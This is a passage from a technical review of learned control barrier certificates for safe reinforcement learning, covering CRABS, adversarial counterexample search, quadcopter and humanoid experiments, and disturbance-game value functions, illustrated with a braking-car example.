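1. It proposes a new state ŝ = s + η·30∇U(s) + √(2η)·ζ, where η is the step size and ζ is random noise from a standard normal distribution.
2. It compares the density at ŝ with the density at s. Because the gradient makes uphill proposals more likely than the reverse move, it multiplies this ratio by the probability density of proposing s from ŝ, divided by that of proposing ŝ from s.
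3. It moves the candidate to ŝ with a probability equal to the result, or with certainty if the result exceeds 1. Otherwise the candidate stays at s.

The penalty is constant on either side of the certified set's edge, so its gradient is zero and can't steer a candidate back. Instead, the penalty makes the acceptance test almost always reject proposals outside the set. After the candidates have moved, training discards any that are uncertified and updates h on the rest.

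Luo and Ma warm-start each search with the candidates from the previous one, because a fresh search for every update would take too long and one gradient step changes h only slightly. Some candidates fall outside the new certified set, and gradient descent brings them back. In the car's training run, the first update raises c to 0.7, and the old worst state at d = 2.5 and v = 5 now has h = −1. Moving straight back to the edge puts it at about d = 3.17, v = 4.53, where the loss is 0.30, already close to the new maximum of 0.35.

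Luo and Ma choose the step size so that the sampler accepts about 60% of proposals. If the steps are tiny, it accepts nearly every proposal but the candidates barely move, and if they are very large, it rejects most proposals and the candidates stay where they are. Roberts and Rosenthal (2004), in *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*, give 0.574 as the optimal acceptance rate for this kind of sampler under certain assumptions, and consider it enough to be fairly close. The target of 0.6 is therefore a conventional choice. A sampler that hits it is taking steps of a sensible size but may still miss some regions with a high loss.

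Gradient ascent without noise would also find high losses, but Luo and Ma expect many of its runs to end at the same state, which would waste most of the 10,000 candidates. Noise keeps the candidates spread over several local maxima and the slopes around them, but makes the search less precise. For the car, if the search also rejects speeds above 5 m/s, the candidates settle on average at h = 0.033 and a third of a metre per second below the limit. Their average loss is 0.067 below the true maximum of 0.39, although the best of 10,000 independent candidates would typically come within 0.001 of it. Replacing the factor 30 with a larger one would bring the candidates closer to the maximum, but would also make it harder for them to move from one local maximum to another.

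The March 2022 revision and the NeurIPS version of Luo and Ma's paper both contain errors in the algorithm. Both put the penalty on certified states, which would drive the candidates out of the set they are supposed to search. Both also let the exploring policy take any action with U ≤ 1, although invariance requires U ≤ 0, so h could fall to −1. The revision's pseudocode reverses the acceptance test and would always reject the best proposals. The gradient formula in the NeurIPS version wrongly computes ν from gradients with respect to the parameters instead of the state, and adds the multiplier term even when s* is inside the set. For the car, this gives ν = 4.8/5 and a gradient of 4.8 − 4.8 = 0, so c would never change. The revision corrects this formula.

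The search takes up much of the training time. A typical run of Luo and Ma's full method takes about 60 hours on one graphics processor for the Swing task, in which a cart swings a pole as far as it safely can. Learning barriers takes 33 of those hours. A typical run on any of their other three tasks takes 12 hours. All four tasks have only two to four state coordinates.

### Ascent along the boundary

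Liu and colleagues work in continuous time, so they only need to check the boundary of the certified set. Their loss at a boundary state is the rate at which h falls under the best allowed action. If the loss is positive, no allowed action can keep the system inside the set, and a larger loss means a more severe violation.

The search begins by collecting states on the boundary. It picks a random point inside the certified set and a second random point close by, then checks whether the line between them crosses the boundary. If it does, the crossing becomes a candidate. In ten dimensions, with Liu and colleagues' published settings, the two points are typically about 0.0015 units apart, so most attempts miss the boundary and collecting a large batch is slow.

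The search then moves each candidate along the boundary to increase the loss. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the state, removes the component that points off the boundary, and takes a step along what remains. Since the boundary is usually curved, a straight step leaves it slightly, so the search brings the candidate back with a few steps of gradient descent on |h|. After 20 such moves, it returns the states in the batch with the highest loss as counterexamples.

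Each search uses a batch of 500 candidates, half of them new and half left over from the previous search. On the car, the leftover candidates account for most of the increase in loss, because a single search changes a candidate very little. With h = d − 0.5v, the loss on the boundary is v − 1. At the learning rate of 0.001 that Liu and colleagues use, the 20 moves in a search would raise a candidate's speed along the boundary by only 0.016 m/s. Going from 3 to 5 m/s would therefore take 125 searches, with the candidate kept from each one to the next. The slopes on a quadcopter may be much steeper. New candidates may land in regions that the old ones never reached, which is also the purpose of the noise in MALA.

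The update then weights the counterexamples by a softmax, which makes a state's weight proportional to the exponential of its loss. Suppose that one state has a loss of 5 and 99 others have a loss of 0. The bad one receives 60% of the weight, compared with 1% in a plain average like Luo and Ma's. (The printed formula sums the weights alone, which always add up to 1. The accompanying text makes clear that they multiply the losses.)

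Liu and colleagues hold the counterexamples fixed during the update and leave out the multiplier term. This omission is less serious than it would be for Luo and Ma's loss. Liu and colleagues' loss uses a rate of change, which compares h at neighbouring states, so training can't lower the loss just by raising h everywhere. For the car, the omission makes no difference because the loss v − 2c does not depend on distance. But if a system's loss changes across the boundary, moving the boundary changes the worst loss, and the update leaves out this effect.

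### The quadcopter experiment

The main test uses the simulated quadcopter that balances a pendulum. Its ten state coordinates are the quadcopter's three orientation angles, the pendulum's two angles, and the rates of change of all five. The controller chooses the thrust and three torques, within limits set by the rotors' maximum power. A state is unsafe when the combined tilt of quadcopter and pendulum exceeds 45 degrees. The dynamics are known exactly and contain no randomness.

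Liu and colleagues compared their barrier with the hand-picked formula and the planning controller from the previous section. They drew 10,000 states from the boundary of each barrier's certified set and counted those at which some allowed action satisfies the condition. To estimate the worst severity, they ran a bigger search than in training, with 10,000 candidates and 50 moves. Finally, they started 5,000 simulated runs, or rollouts, at random states inside each set. In each rollout, a safety filter corrected the actions of one of three task controllers. A rollout counted as safe if the system was still in the certified set just after reaching the boundary.

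| | Learned barrier | Hand-designed barrier | Planning controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary states that satisfy the condition | 99.00% | 78.68% | – |
| Severity, mean ± standard deviation | 1.75 ± 2.40 | 4.99 ± 3.78 | – |
| Worst severity found | 15.19 | 29.50 | – |
| Safe rollouts, passive controller | 99.62% | 78.68% | 99.06% |
| Safe rollouts, stabilizing controller | 99.62% | 80.28% | 99.54% |
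| Safe rollouts, aggressive stabilizing controller | 99.02% | 80.28% | 99.44% |

The learned barrier fails at about 100 of the 10,000 boundary states and the hand-designed one at more than 2,100. The mean severity must be an average over the failing states alone, because if 1% of states fail with a severity of at most 15.19, they can't raise the average over all states above 0.16. The typical failure is mild, but the worst is almost nine times as severe as the mean. Liu and colleagues call the worst violation large but rarely encountered. They attribute the learned barrier's remaining failures to either imperfect training or the limits of a finite network.

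A rollout counts as unsafe if the system leaves the certified set, which is smaller than the set of allowed states. Liu and colleagues expect that the system will usually still be in an allowed state when this happens, so an unsafe rollout is not necessarily an accident. The percentages measure the reliability of a single intervention, because each rollout ends after its first contact with the boundary. A quadcopter in use might reach the boundary many times. If every contact carried the same independent 0.38% risk, about 32% of flights would have left the certified set after 100 contacts.

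Liu and colleagues also tested the barrier on systems other than the one it was trained for, using the ordinary stabilizing controller. The share of safe rollouts was 97.51% when the quadcopter's moments of inertia were 1.5 times the assumed values, 89.18% at twice those values, and 53.33% at five times. A body that is harder to turn needs earlier intervention than the barrier provides. Lower inertia did no harm, with 99.66% of rollouts safe at three quarters of the assumed values. Random disturbances reduced the safe share to 99.42% at a noise variance of 1 and 85.84% at a variance of 10.

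Liu and colleagues trained five barriers from different random starting points and published one chosen for its balance of performance and size, so the table describes a good run rather than an average one. All five runs eventually brought the share of failing boundary states close to zero. Training worked only after they changed variables, replacing some angular velocities in the network's input with linear ones.

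### One counterexample or many

A search for the worst state needs to return only one state, and the gradient formula uses only one. In practice, a single counterexample works badly. Liu and colleagues measured how long training took to bring the loss below a fixed threshold with different batch sizes:

| Batch size | Training time |
|---|---|
| 1 | did not finish |
| 10 | 2.50 hours |
| 50 | 1.88 hours |
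| 100 | 1.88 hours |
| 500 | 11.00 hours |

One reason they give for using batches is to avoid deadlock, in which repairing h at one counterexample causes a violation at another. On their toy pendulum, the severe violations form two groups, one with the pendulum falling left and one with it falling right. An update based on a single counterexample may repair one side but damage the other, whereas a batch can include counterexamples from both. This problem couldn't arise in the car's training run, because a larger c reduces the loss at every point on the boundary.

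Their other reason for using a large batch is that the search never finds the exact worst state. The gradient formula holds only at that state, and a gradient computed elsewhere may point in the wrong direction. A larger batch is more likely to include a state near the true maximum, and averaging reduces the influence of any single bad gradient.

Beyond 100 candidates, the extra search time outweighs these benefits. Liu and colleagues say the time jumps to 11 hours mainly because of the sampling of boundary points. The ablation probably also explains why their main text gives a training time of about 2 hours and the appendix gives 14 ± 4 hours. The first figure fits a batch of 50 or 100, and the second fits the batch of 500 in their list of settings. Liu and colleagues report only the time to reach the threshold, so it is unclear whether the slower runs produced better barriers. A batch of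 500 might leave fewer severe violations even if it takes six times as long.

### Where to search

When the condition applies only on the boundary, the search can be limited to the boundary, which has one dimension fewer than the certified set. The stricter condition limits how fast h may fall everywhere, and Liu and colleagues note that a search for its violations would have to cover the whole domain. Boundary search also requires a function whose zero level marks the boundary. The planning controller has no such function, so its column in the table above has no boundary results.

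*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) checks the entire boundary h = 0 rather than sampled points. It encloses the boundary in small sets and bounds the rate of change of h over each one. When the total loss reaches zero, the network is a valid certificate.

In discrete time, the search has to include the interior of the set. The car's worst violation is on the edge because its loss decreases as h(s) rises, but a neural barrier's worst violation can be anywhere in the set. MALA covers both cases because its candidates move freely through the interior and collect at the edge if the loss is highest there.

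Searching the interior becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows. Liu and colleagues' quadcopter barriers certified between 0.006% and 0.02% of the domain. If Luo and Ma's 10,000 candidates started at random states in that domain, probably no more than two would fall inside the certified set. The rest would have to reach it by gradient descent, and would arrive at its edge.

A search could also concentrate on states near the policy's own trajectories. These states matter most for the task, and a learned dynamics model is usually most accurate there because its data come from there. Luo and Ma want their certificates to cover only states near the trajectories of current and past policies, so that the network does not waste capacity on low-reward regions. Their adversary still searches the whole certified set.

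Searching only along the car's trajectories would miss every violation of the initial barrier. A car that starts 30 m from the wall at 5 m/s and brakes as planned stops with 23.75 m to spare, and h stays positive throughout. A search along this run would accept h = d − 0.5v without updating it. If a safety filter used that barrier with a policy that tends to coast, the filter would let the car come within 2.5 m of the wall at 5 m/s, although the car needs 6.25 m to stop.

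## Training the policy and the barrier together

A barrier certificate holds for only one policy, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the policy to earn more reward. Luo and Ma's algorithm, CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), therefore trains the policy, the barrier and a dynamics model in turn. It also uses the current barrier to limit which actions the system may try while collecting more data.

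### One round of CRABS

CRABS starts from a policy that is already safe but earns little reward. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Run a noisy version of the current policy and keep the system inside the certified set while recording what happens.
2. Fit five neural networks to all the data so far, each predicting the next state.
3. Retrain the barrier against the adversary, holding the policy and the five networks fixed.
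4. Adjust the policy to earn more reward.
5. Search for certified states from which the adjusted policy would leave the certified set, and correct the policy there.

CRABS alternates between steps 4 and 5, running each 2,000 times per round. The current barrier should then certify the new policy, so the next round can use that policy to collect data. The printed algorithm collects its first data before it has trained any barrier, so safety in the first round presumably depends only on the initial policy.

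Each of the five networks predicts a most likely next state and a spread around it. CRABS discards the spreads and treats the five predicted states as the set of possible next states. The networks learn from the same data and differ only in their random starting weights and training batches. Luo and Ma call the result a coarse approximation of a calibrated model. Any error that all five networks share carries over to the barrier.

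### Exploring inside the certified set

At each time step of data collection, CRABS samples 100 random actions around the policy's own action and executes one whose five predicted next states all have h ≥ 0. If none of the 100 qualifies, it executes the policy's action without noise. If the certificate is valid and the model is calibrated, this noiseless action always keeps the system in the certified set, so the rule makes any exploring policy safe.

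In the braking car example, this leaves the exploring policy less freedom as h falls. Suppose the certified policy always brakes at the full 2 m/s², h = d − v²/4, and the exploring policy proposes random braking strengths between 0 and 2 m/s². At 10 m/s with h = 1 or more, every proposal passes, since even coasting lowers h by only 1. With h = 0.5, the car must brake at about 1 m/s² or harder, and about half of the proposals pass. With h = 0.01, only about 1% pass, so the chance that at least one of the 100 proposals passes is 64%. At h = 0, only full braking is allowed, and the fallback takes over.

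If CRABS used the fallback too often, it would collect data only on what the certified policy does. It therefore usually proposes actions from a noisy version of that policy, which is roughly safe on its own and tends to visit high-reward states as training goes on. In three of their four tasks, Luo and Ma collect one episode per round. In the hardest, Swing, they collect six: two with uniformly random proposals, two with the current policy and two with extra noise.

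### Improving the policy without losing the certificate

CRABS uses a modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for step 4. SAC trains a second network, Q, to predict the total future reward that follows an action, then shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q while keeping some randomness. If an action has U > 0, meaning at least one predicted next state is uncertified, CRABS replaces its Q value with −C − U, where C is a large constant. The policy therefore learns not to propose actions that the exploration rule would reject, so the fallback is needed less often.

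This change affects only the noisy proposals, at states that the system has already visited. Luo and Ma consider it largely a technical convenience and rely on step 5 to keep the policy certified. There, the Langevin search from the previous section looks for the certified state s* at which the policy's own action has the highest loss. CRABS then changes the policy's parameters θ to reduce that loss, using the gradient

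∇θ U(s*, π_θ(s*), h).

The corresponding gradient for the barrier has an extra term for the movement of the certified set's edge. The policy's gradient has no such term, because changing the policy does not change h and so does not move the edge.

For example, suppose the car earns reward for arriving quickly, and step 4 has weakened its braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s². At d = 25 and v = 10, the car is on the edge of the certified set, and one step later h is about −0.25. Each extra 1 m/s² of braking would raise that value by about 0.5, so step 5 strengthens the braking again. At d = 30, the same weak braking keeps the car well inside the set, so step 5 doesn't correct it. A neural policy can learn to brake gently far from the edge and hard close to it, which earns more reward than braking hard everywhere.

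### How the certified set grows

The certified set grows mainly because the dynamics model improves. Suppose the model puts the car's deceleration under full braking between 1.8 and 2 m/s². A valid barrier must then hold at 1.8 m/s², so it certifies the car at 10 m/s only if there is at least 27.8 m of road ahead. If more data narrow the range to between 1.95 and 2 m/s², 25.6 m is enough, which is close to the true stopping distance of 25 m.

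One hard stop anywhere would reveal the strength of the car's brakes, but a neural dynamics model is usually accurate only near its data, so the certified set grows gradually. Runs near its edge improve the predictions just beyond it, and the next barrier can include some of those states. On a cart-pole task, Luo and Ma measured the model's uncertainty at a state as the largest distance between any two of the five networks' predictions. At first the predictions agreed only around the initial policy's trajectories. As the data became more diverse, they agreed over a wider area, and the certified set expanded.

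### Four tasks without an accident

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two simulated systems, a pendulum with a weak motor and a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum has two state coordinates and the cart-pole has four. In the table, θ is the pole's angle from vertical in radians and x is the cart's position.

| Task | System | Reward per step | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | Pendulum | −θ² | θ is beyond ±1.5 |
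| Tilt | Pendulum | −(θ + 0.41)² | θ is beyond ±1.5 |
| Move | Cart-pole | x² | θ is beyond ±0.2 or x beyond ±0.9 |
| Swing | Cart-pole | θ² | θ is beyond ±1.5 or x beyond ±0.9 |

In every task except Upright, the policy earns more reward by moving closer to danger. In Tilt, the reward is highest for holding the pole at the largest angle the motor can support, and a pole that overshoots this angle can easily fall. Move rewards driving the cart towards the end of its track, and Swing rewards letting the pole swing almost to the horizontal. An accident ends the episode and deducts 30 points.

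The experiments compared CRABS with four other methods. Ordinary SAC learns about danger only from the penalty. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far each update may change the policy and tries to keep the expected number of accidents below a threshold. RecoveryRL and SQRL both learn to predict accidents from earlier data, and RecoveryRL also has a separate policy for getting out of danger. SAC and CPO started from the same kind of safe policy as CRABS. RecoveryRL and SQRL received 40,000 steps of earlier data, including accidents that the comparison did not count.

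CRABS had no accidents in any of its four training runs on each task. The other methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the pendulum, and several hundred on some tasks. CPO's results varied with the random seed, and in some runs it kept having accidents until its computing budget ran out. While tuning SAC, Luo and Ma raised its penalty from 30 to 100, but this did little to make it safer. It still had around 167 violations, and its total reward was sometimes still below 2 after a million steps.

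CRABS reached what Luo and Ma call reasonable rewards on all four tasks and learned fastest at the beginning, but SAC finished with the highest reward on Move and Swing. RecoveryRL and SQRL learned faster than SAC on Move but failed to learn a good policy on Swing. The paper reports rewards mainly as curves, so it doesn't give the exact amount of reward lost by avoiding accidents. Each run took 12 to 60 hours of computing.

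Sixteen runs without an accident are strong evidence that CRABS is far safer than its competitors on these tasks, but they don't show that accidents are impossible. If the runs were independent and equally risky, zero accidents in 16 runs would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an accident in up to 17% of runs. The risk per episode would be much lower, since each run contains many episodes.

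Luo and Ma also tried CRABS with a hand-designed barrier that they did not train. It earned little reward and had many accidents. They suspect that the adversarial correction made the policy hard to improve, and that the policy sometimes could not find an action that stayed in the certified set. The second explanation implies that the hand-designed function was not a valid barrier for this system. The experiment therefore shows how hard it is to design a valid barrier by hand, but not whether a learned barrier would beat a valid hand-designed one.

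### Accidents that the count leaves out

CRABS needs a safe initial policy, which Luo and Ma obtained by ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran SAC for 100,000 steps, checked the policy every 10,000 steps and picked the first one that was safe. SAC has no protection against accidents while it learns, and the count of zero accidents excludes this preliminary training. The comparison with SAC and CPO is still fair, because both also started with a safe policy. But the result does not show that a robot could learn these tasks from scratch without an accident.

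On Move and Swing, CRABS also started with a dynamics model pretrained on 500 safe trajectories, which Luo and Ma collected by adding various kinds of noise to the initial policy. Each trajectory had up to 1,000 steps, so the data could include as many as 500,000. Anyone with a safe initial policy could collect similar data, but no barrier would protect the system during collection.

A real robot would need another source for its first policy, such as a cautious hand-written controller or training in simulation. This is fairly easy for many machines, because a parked car or a motionless robot arm is already safe. It is harder for a system that must constantly act to avoid an accident, such as a drone in flight or a robot balancing on two legs.

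### Starting episodes at doubtful states

A barrier can also show where a policy needs more practice. A car that always brakes early never comes near the edge of the certified set, so its policy learns little about what to do there. Starting some training episodes close to the edge gives the policy that practice.

Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, tried almost-barrier functions on simulated cars that follow a track. An almost-barrier function may break the invariance condition on a small, known part of its boundary. They trained a driving policy first and then a barrier for it. Next they divided the area around the boundary into small cells, tried to certify the condition in each one, and retrained the barrier on the violations they found.

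| Simulation | Certified share of boundary | Rounds of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Simple car without tyre slip | 99.05% | 50 |
| Car with tyre slip | 86.4% | 440 |
| TORCS racing simulator | 91.14% | 587 |

The remaining cells are doubtful, since the car may or may not be safe there. In the two harder simulations, the barrier uses only the car's distance from the centre of the track and its angle to the track. Two cars with the same distance and angle but different speeds therefore get the same value of h, even if only one of them can stay on the track.

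In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another standard reinforcement learning algorithm. After 150 updates they trained a barrier, and from then on they occasionally started episodes at states on its boundary. The policy's performance curve rose above plain PPO's. But they did not compare this with starting at random states, so the improvement may come from more varied starting points rather than from the barrier. The method also needs a simulator that can start a car in any state, which TORCS cannot do.

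*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) avoids that requirement by training two certificates for the same policy. The region certified by the first starts at the initial states and grows, while the region certified by the second starts with nearly all states and shrinks. States that only the second certifies are doubtful. Both certificates are linear functions of a short numerical code that a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, computes from an image of the system. States that look alike have similar codes, so the method can also find doubtful states close to those already seen.

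Training has two phases of 100,000 episodes each. The first is ordinary PPO. For the second, Prashant and Easwaran record 1,000 trajectories, find those that pass through doubtful states, and train the policy further from their starting states. The policy then starts in an ordinary state but is likely to reach a doubtful one. It may never train on a dangerous state that none of the recorded trajectories reach.

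The method was tested on CartPole, a cart that balances a pole and has four state coordinates, and Ant, a four-legged walking robot with far more. The evaluation computed a lower and an upper estimate of each policy's probability of breaking a safety rule. Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ant: risk | Ant: reward | CartPole: risk | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21–0.48 | 0.80 |
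| Then doubtful starts | 0.09–0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.96 |
| Then more ordinary PPO | 0.20–0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21–0.43 | 0.91 |
| Then curriculum adversarial training | 0.09–0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10–0.19 | 0.95 |

Training from doubtful starting states lowered the upper estimate of the violation rate by more than half on both systems, while more ordinary training barely changed it on CartPole and raised it on Ant. Curriculum adversarial training, an existing method that increasingly disturbs the policy as it learns, did nearly as well without any certificate. The lower estimates are less reliable than the upper ones because the theorem that Prashant and Easwaran cite only limits the violation rate from above. Even the best upper estimates, 0.18 and 0.15, allow for about one unsafe run in six or seven. Choosing better starting states made the policies safer, but nothing prevented accidents during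 training.

### When a barrier is already available

Learning a barrier takes a lot of computing time, more than half of the total on Swing. If engineers already know a valid barrier, they can train the policy with it directly, as Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) do in *CBF-RL*.

Their main test is a navigation task in which an agent must reach a goal without touching walls or obstacles. The agent sets its velocity directly, so it can stop at once, and the distance h to the nearest obstacle or wall is a valid control barrier function. A safety filter enforces ḣ ≥ −αh. With α = 1, an agent half a metre from an obstacle may approach it at no more than 0.5 m/s. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 2 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.5 m/s and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. The filter uses a short formula instead of solving an optimization problem at every step, so it can run in thousands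 of simulations at once.

The policy also loses reward when the filter changes its action, and larger changes lose more. CRABS similarly discourages actions that its exploration rule would reject by assigning them a low Q-value. A second reward term is meant to penalize actions that break the barrier condition. As printed, however, it is zero when the condition fails and positive when the condition holds with a margin, so it would reward the agent for moving away from obstacles.

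Yang and colleagues trained policies with and without the filter and the reward terms, then measured how often each reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments.

| Used in training | Success with a filter in the test | Success without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward terms | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward terms only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When tested without a filter, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than one trained without it. It had probably learned to rely on the filter's corrections, since steering at an obstacle never led to a crash in training. Adding the reward terms fixed this almost entirely. Training with both the filter and the reward terms raised success in unfiltered tests by only 0.8 percentage points over the reward terms alone, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 tests. The difference was clearer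 when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the motion, with 91.7% success for both together and 87.6% for the reward terms alone. The filter also prevented collisions during training, which the reward terms alone did not.

They then used the method to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A barrier over all of its joint angles and speeds would be very hard to design, so they chose barriers for a few simple quantities. For walking, h is the robot's distance from an obstacle, and for climbing stairs it is the distance from the moving foot to the next riser. The real robot avoided obstacles without a filter, even when its operator steered it towards them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high, where a robot trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. The barriers are valid only for a simplified robot that can change its velocity instantly, so they do not guarantee the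 real robot's safety, although the trained behaviour worked in these tests.

Whether to learn a barrier depends mostly on how quickly the system can respond. If it can stop almost at once, distance is a good barrier and learning one adds little. For a system with weak motors or a lot of momentum, distance is not enough, but an engineer who knows the dynamics may still be able to derive a valid barrier. Learning is most useful when the dynamics are unknown or too complicated for that.

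### Beyond four dimensions

Luo and Ma deliberately kept their tasks small and left larger ones as an open problem. In their experience, the main obstacle is the dynamics model, which needs much more data in higher dimensions and was hard to make accurate even near states the policy had visited. Liu and colleagues did not have this problem with their barrier for the ten-dimensional quadcopter because they knew the dynamics exactly.

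Several projects from 2026 train policies with barriers on other systems, though each leaves out part of what CRABS does. *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions* (Li, Kan and colleagues, 2026) handles the largest systems. It builds the safety filter into the policy, so that training accounts for how the filter will change each action. This requires solving an optimization problem at every step and differentiating its solution, which had mostly limited earlier work to 16 state dimensions or fewer. The paper uses faster approximations for both operations to train controllers for groups of agents with up to 1,200 state dimensions and 400 control dimensions. This reduces the computation needed to train through a filter, but finding a barrier for the filter to use is a separate problem.

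Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, do learn the barrier and the policy together, for a small vehicle with ten degrees of freedom. The vehicle learns by imitating an expert's recorded paths. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called a discriminator learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, while the policy learns to fool it. Vishwakarma and colleagues build the discriminator from a barrier function. It scores each step by

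h(s′) − h(s) + α(h(s)),

which is non-negative exactly when the step meets the barrier condition. Training raises the score on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's.

In a simulated maze with a wall that was absent during training, the barrier reduced the collision rates of two imitation methods to zero, from 20.5% for GAIL and 12.3% for MPAIL. A third method had no collisions with or without the barrier. On the real vehicle, GAIL collided in 10 of 20 trials and MPAIL in 6 without a barrier, and neither collided with one. However, with a barrier, MPAIL reached the goal in 13 of 20 trials and GAIL in only one.

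This barrier provides a weaker safety guarantee than one from CRABS. Training treats every state that the policy visits as unsafe, so a negative h may mean only that the expert never visited that state. The adversary compares two sets of recorded behaviour rather than searching for states that violate the barrier condition. The vehicle also continued to collide during training, although less often as it learned.

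*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) presents PECTS, a method closer to CRABS and tested at a similar scale, on simulated robots with three or four physical state coordinates. PECTS learns a dynamics model and a barrier together, then plans by simulating many action sequences and replacing the parts that break the barrier condition. It trains the barrier without an adversary, using states that the robot has visited or sensed nearby. After training, all 6,000 test episodes across six tasks were safe, but the study does not report how many accidents happened during training.

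A simpler method came close to this result. It used the same kind of planner with a network that only classifies states as safe or unsafe, and it was safe in every test episode on five of the six tasks and in 89.5% of episodes on the other. One reason may be that the designers built some of what a barrier would learn into the robots' sensors. For the robot with momentum, the sensor enlarges each obstacle in proportion to the square of the approach speed before it labels nearby states. Stopping distance also grows with the square of speed (it is v²/4 for the car), so the sensor supplies much of what the barrier would otherwise have had to learn. Kaypak and colleagues acknowledge this reliance on elaborate sensors as a limitation.

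## Training against an adversary that acts over whole trajectories

The adversaries described so far search for a state at which a single step breaks the invariance condition. An adversary can also be a disturbance policy, a neural network that chooses a bounded disturbance at every step and is trained to drive the system into an unsafe state. Small disturbances can add up over many steps. Suppose a downhill slope reduces the braking car's deceleration by up to 0.2 m/s². At 10 m/s, one step on the slope reduces the car's final gap to the wall by about 10 cm. If the slope continues until the car stops, the gap shrinks by 2.8 m.

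This kind of training estimates how close the system will come to failure under the worst sequence of disturbances and uses that estimate as the barrier, rather than starting from a candidate barrier and looking for places where it fails.

### The safety game

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat safety as a game between a controller, which picks actions, and an opponent, which picks disturbances w. The next state is s′ = T(s, a, w). The designer supplies a safety margin g(s) that is negative exactly at the unsafe states. For the car, g = d. The value of a state, V(s), is the smallest margin that occurs from s onwards when both sides play as well as possible. It satisfies the Isaacs equation, named after a founder of the theory of such games:

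V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′) }.

The outer minimum accounts for the smallest margin of a run occurring either now or later. Inside it, the controller picks the action that leads to the highest value. As a cautious assumption, the opponent moves second and picks the worst disturbance for that action.

For the car on the slope, the best policy is full braking and the worst disturbance is the full slope. The car then slows at 1.8 m/s², so V = d − v²/3.6. At 10 m/s and 30 m from the wall, V is about 2.2, so the car can always stop at least 2.2 m short of the wall.

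The exact V is a control barrier function that accounts for disturbances. By the equation, V(s) is at most g(s), so V is negative at every unsafe state. V(s) is also at most the max-min term, so some action keeps V(s′) at or above V(s) whatever the disturbance. If V(s) ≥ 0, that action leads to another state with V ≥ 0, so invariance holds.

No valid barrier can certify more states than V. From any state that a valid barrier certifies, some policy avoids the unsafe states forever, whatever the disturbances. The margin then never drops below zero, so V is non-negative at that state. The states with V ≥ 0 therefore form the largest set that any controller can keep safe.

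For small systems, engineers can compute V on a grid by applying the equation repeatedly. The number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates, so the method becomes impractical beyond five or six coordinates. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) used about 91 million cells for a small robot car with five state coordinates. Larger systems need an approximation, such as a neural network.

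### A barrier over states and actions

A safety filter based on V has to compute V(s′) for every action it considers, which requires a dynamics model. Oh and colleagues avoid this with an action-value function like the one in SAC, except that it predicts the safety margin instead of the reward:

Q(s, a, w) = min{ g(s), V(s′) }.

The inputs of Q are the current state, the action and the disturbance, so a network that has learned Q needs no separate prediction of the next state. The barrier condition becomes

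min over w of Q(s, a, w) ≥ β(V(s)),

where β is an increasing function with β(0) = 0 and β(r) ≤ r. At states with V(s) ≥ 0, this is the same as requiring V(s′) ≥ β(V(s)) for every disturbance, because g(s) is already at least V(s). With β(r) = (1 − α)r, it is the discrete-time condition of Tan and colleagues with disturbances added. Some action always satisfies it, since the best action keeps V from falling at all.

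Suppose β(r) = 0.9r and a car is moving at 10 m/s, 32 m from the wall, where V is about 4.2. If the task policy proposes coasting, the safety filter brakes just enough to meet the condition, at about 1.2 m/s², which keeps V at 3.8 or more. A switching filter instead leaves the proposal alone as long as the next state has V ≥ 0, and otherwise takes the safest available action. On the full slope, it would let the car coast for three steps and then brake as hard as possible. Both filters are safe if V is exact, but if the estimate of V is slightly too high, the switching filter may act too late, while the gradual one has already begun to brake.

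### Learning the value by playing the game

Oh and colleagues train three networks in a simulator. The critic estimates Q, the controller chooses an action from the state, and the disturbance network chooses w from the state and the action. The simulator only has to return the next state, so the method works even if nobody can write down its equations. For each recorded step from s to s′, the critic's loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a, w) and the target

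(1 − γ)g(s′) + γ min{ g(s′), Q(s′, a′, w′) }.

Here a′ and w′ are the current networks' outputs at s′, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Q in the target comes from a slowly updated copy of the critic, so the target doesn't change abruptly with each update. Training adjusts the controller to raise Q and adjusts the disturbance network to lower it.

A critic trained on this target approximates V(s′) rather than min{g(s), V(s′)}. The two give the same condition wherever V(s) ≥ 0. But at an unsafe state from which the system can return to safety, V(s′) may be positive, so the certified set has to exclude states with g(s) < 0 explicitly.

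The discount helps the repeated updates converge but makes the value too high, because the current margin still counts even when a later one is smaller. For the car without the slope, γ = 0.99 gives a value of about d − 21.2 at 10 m/s, although the car needs 25 m to stop. A car with 22 m of road would therefore be classified as safe even though it would hit the wall. The error disappears as γ approaches 1.

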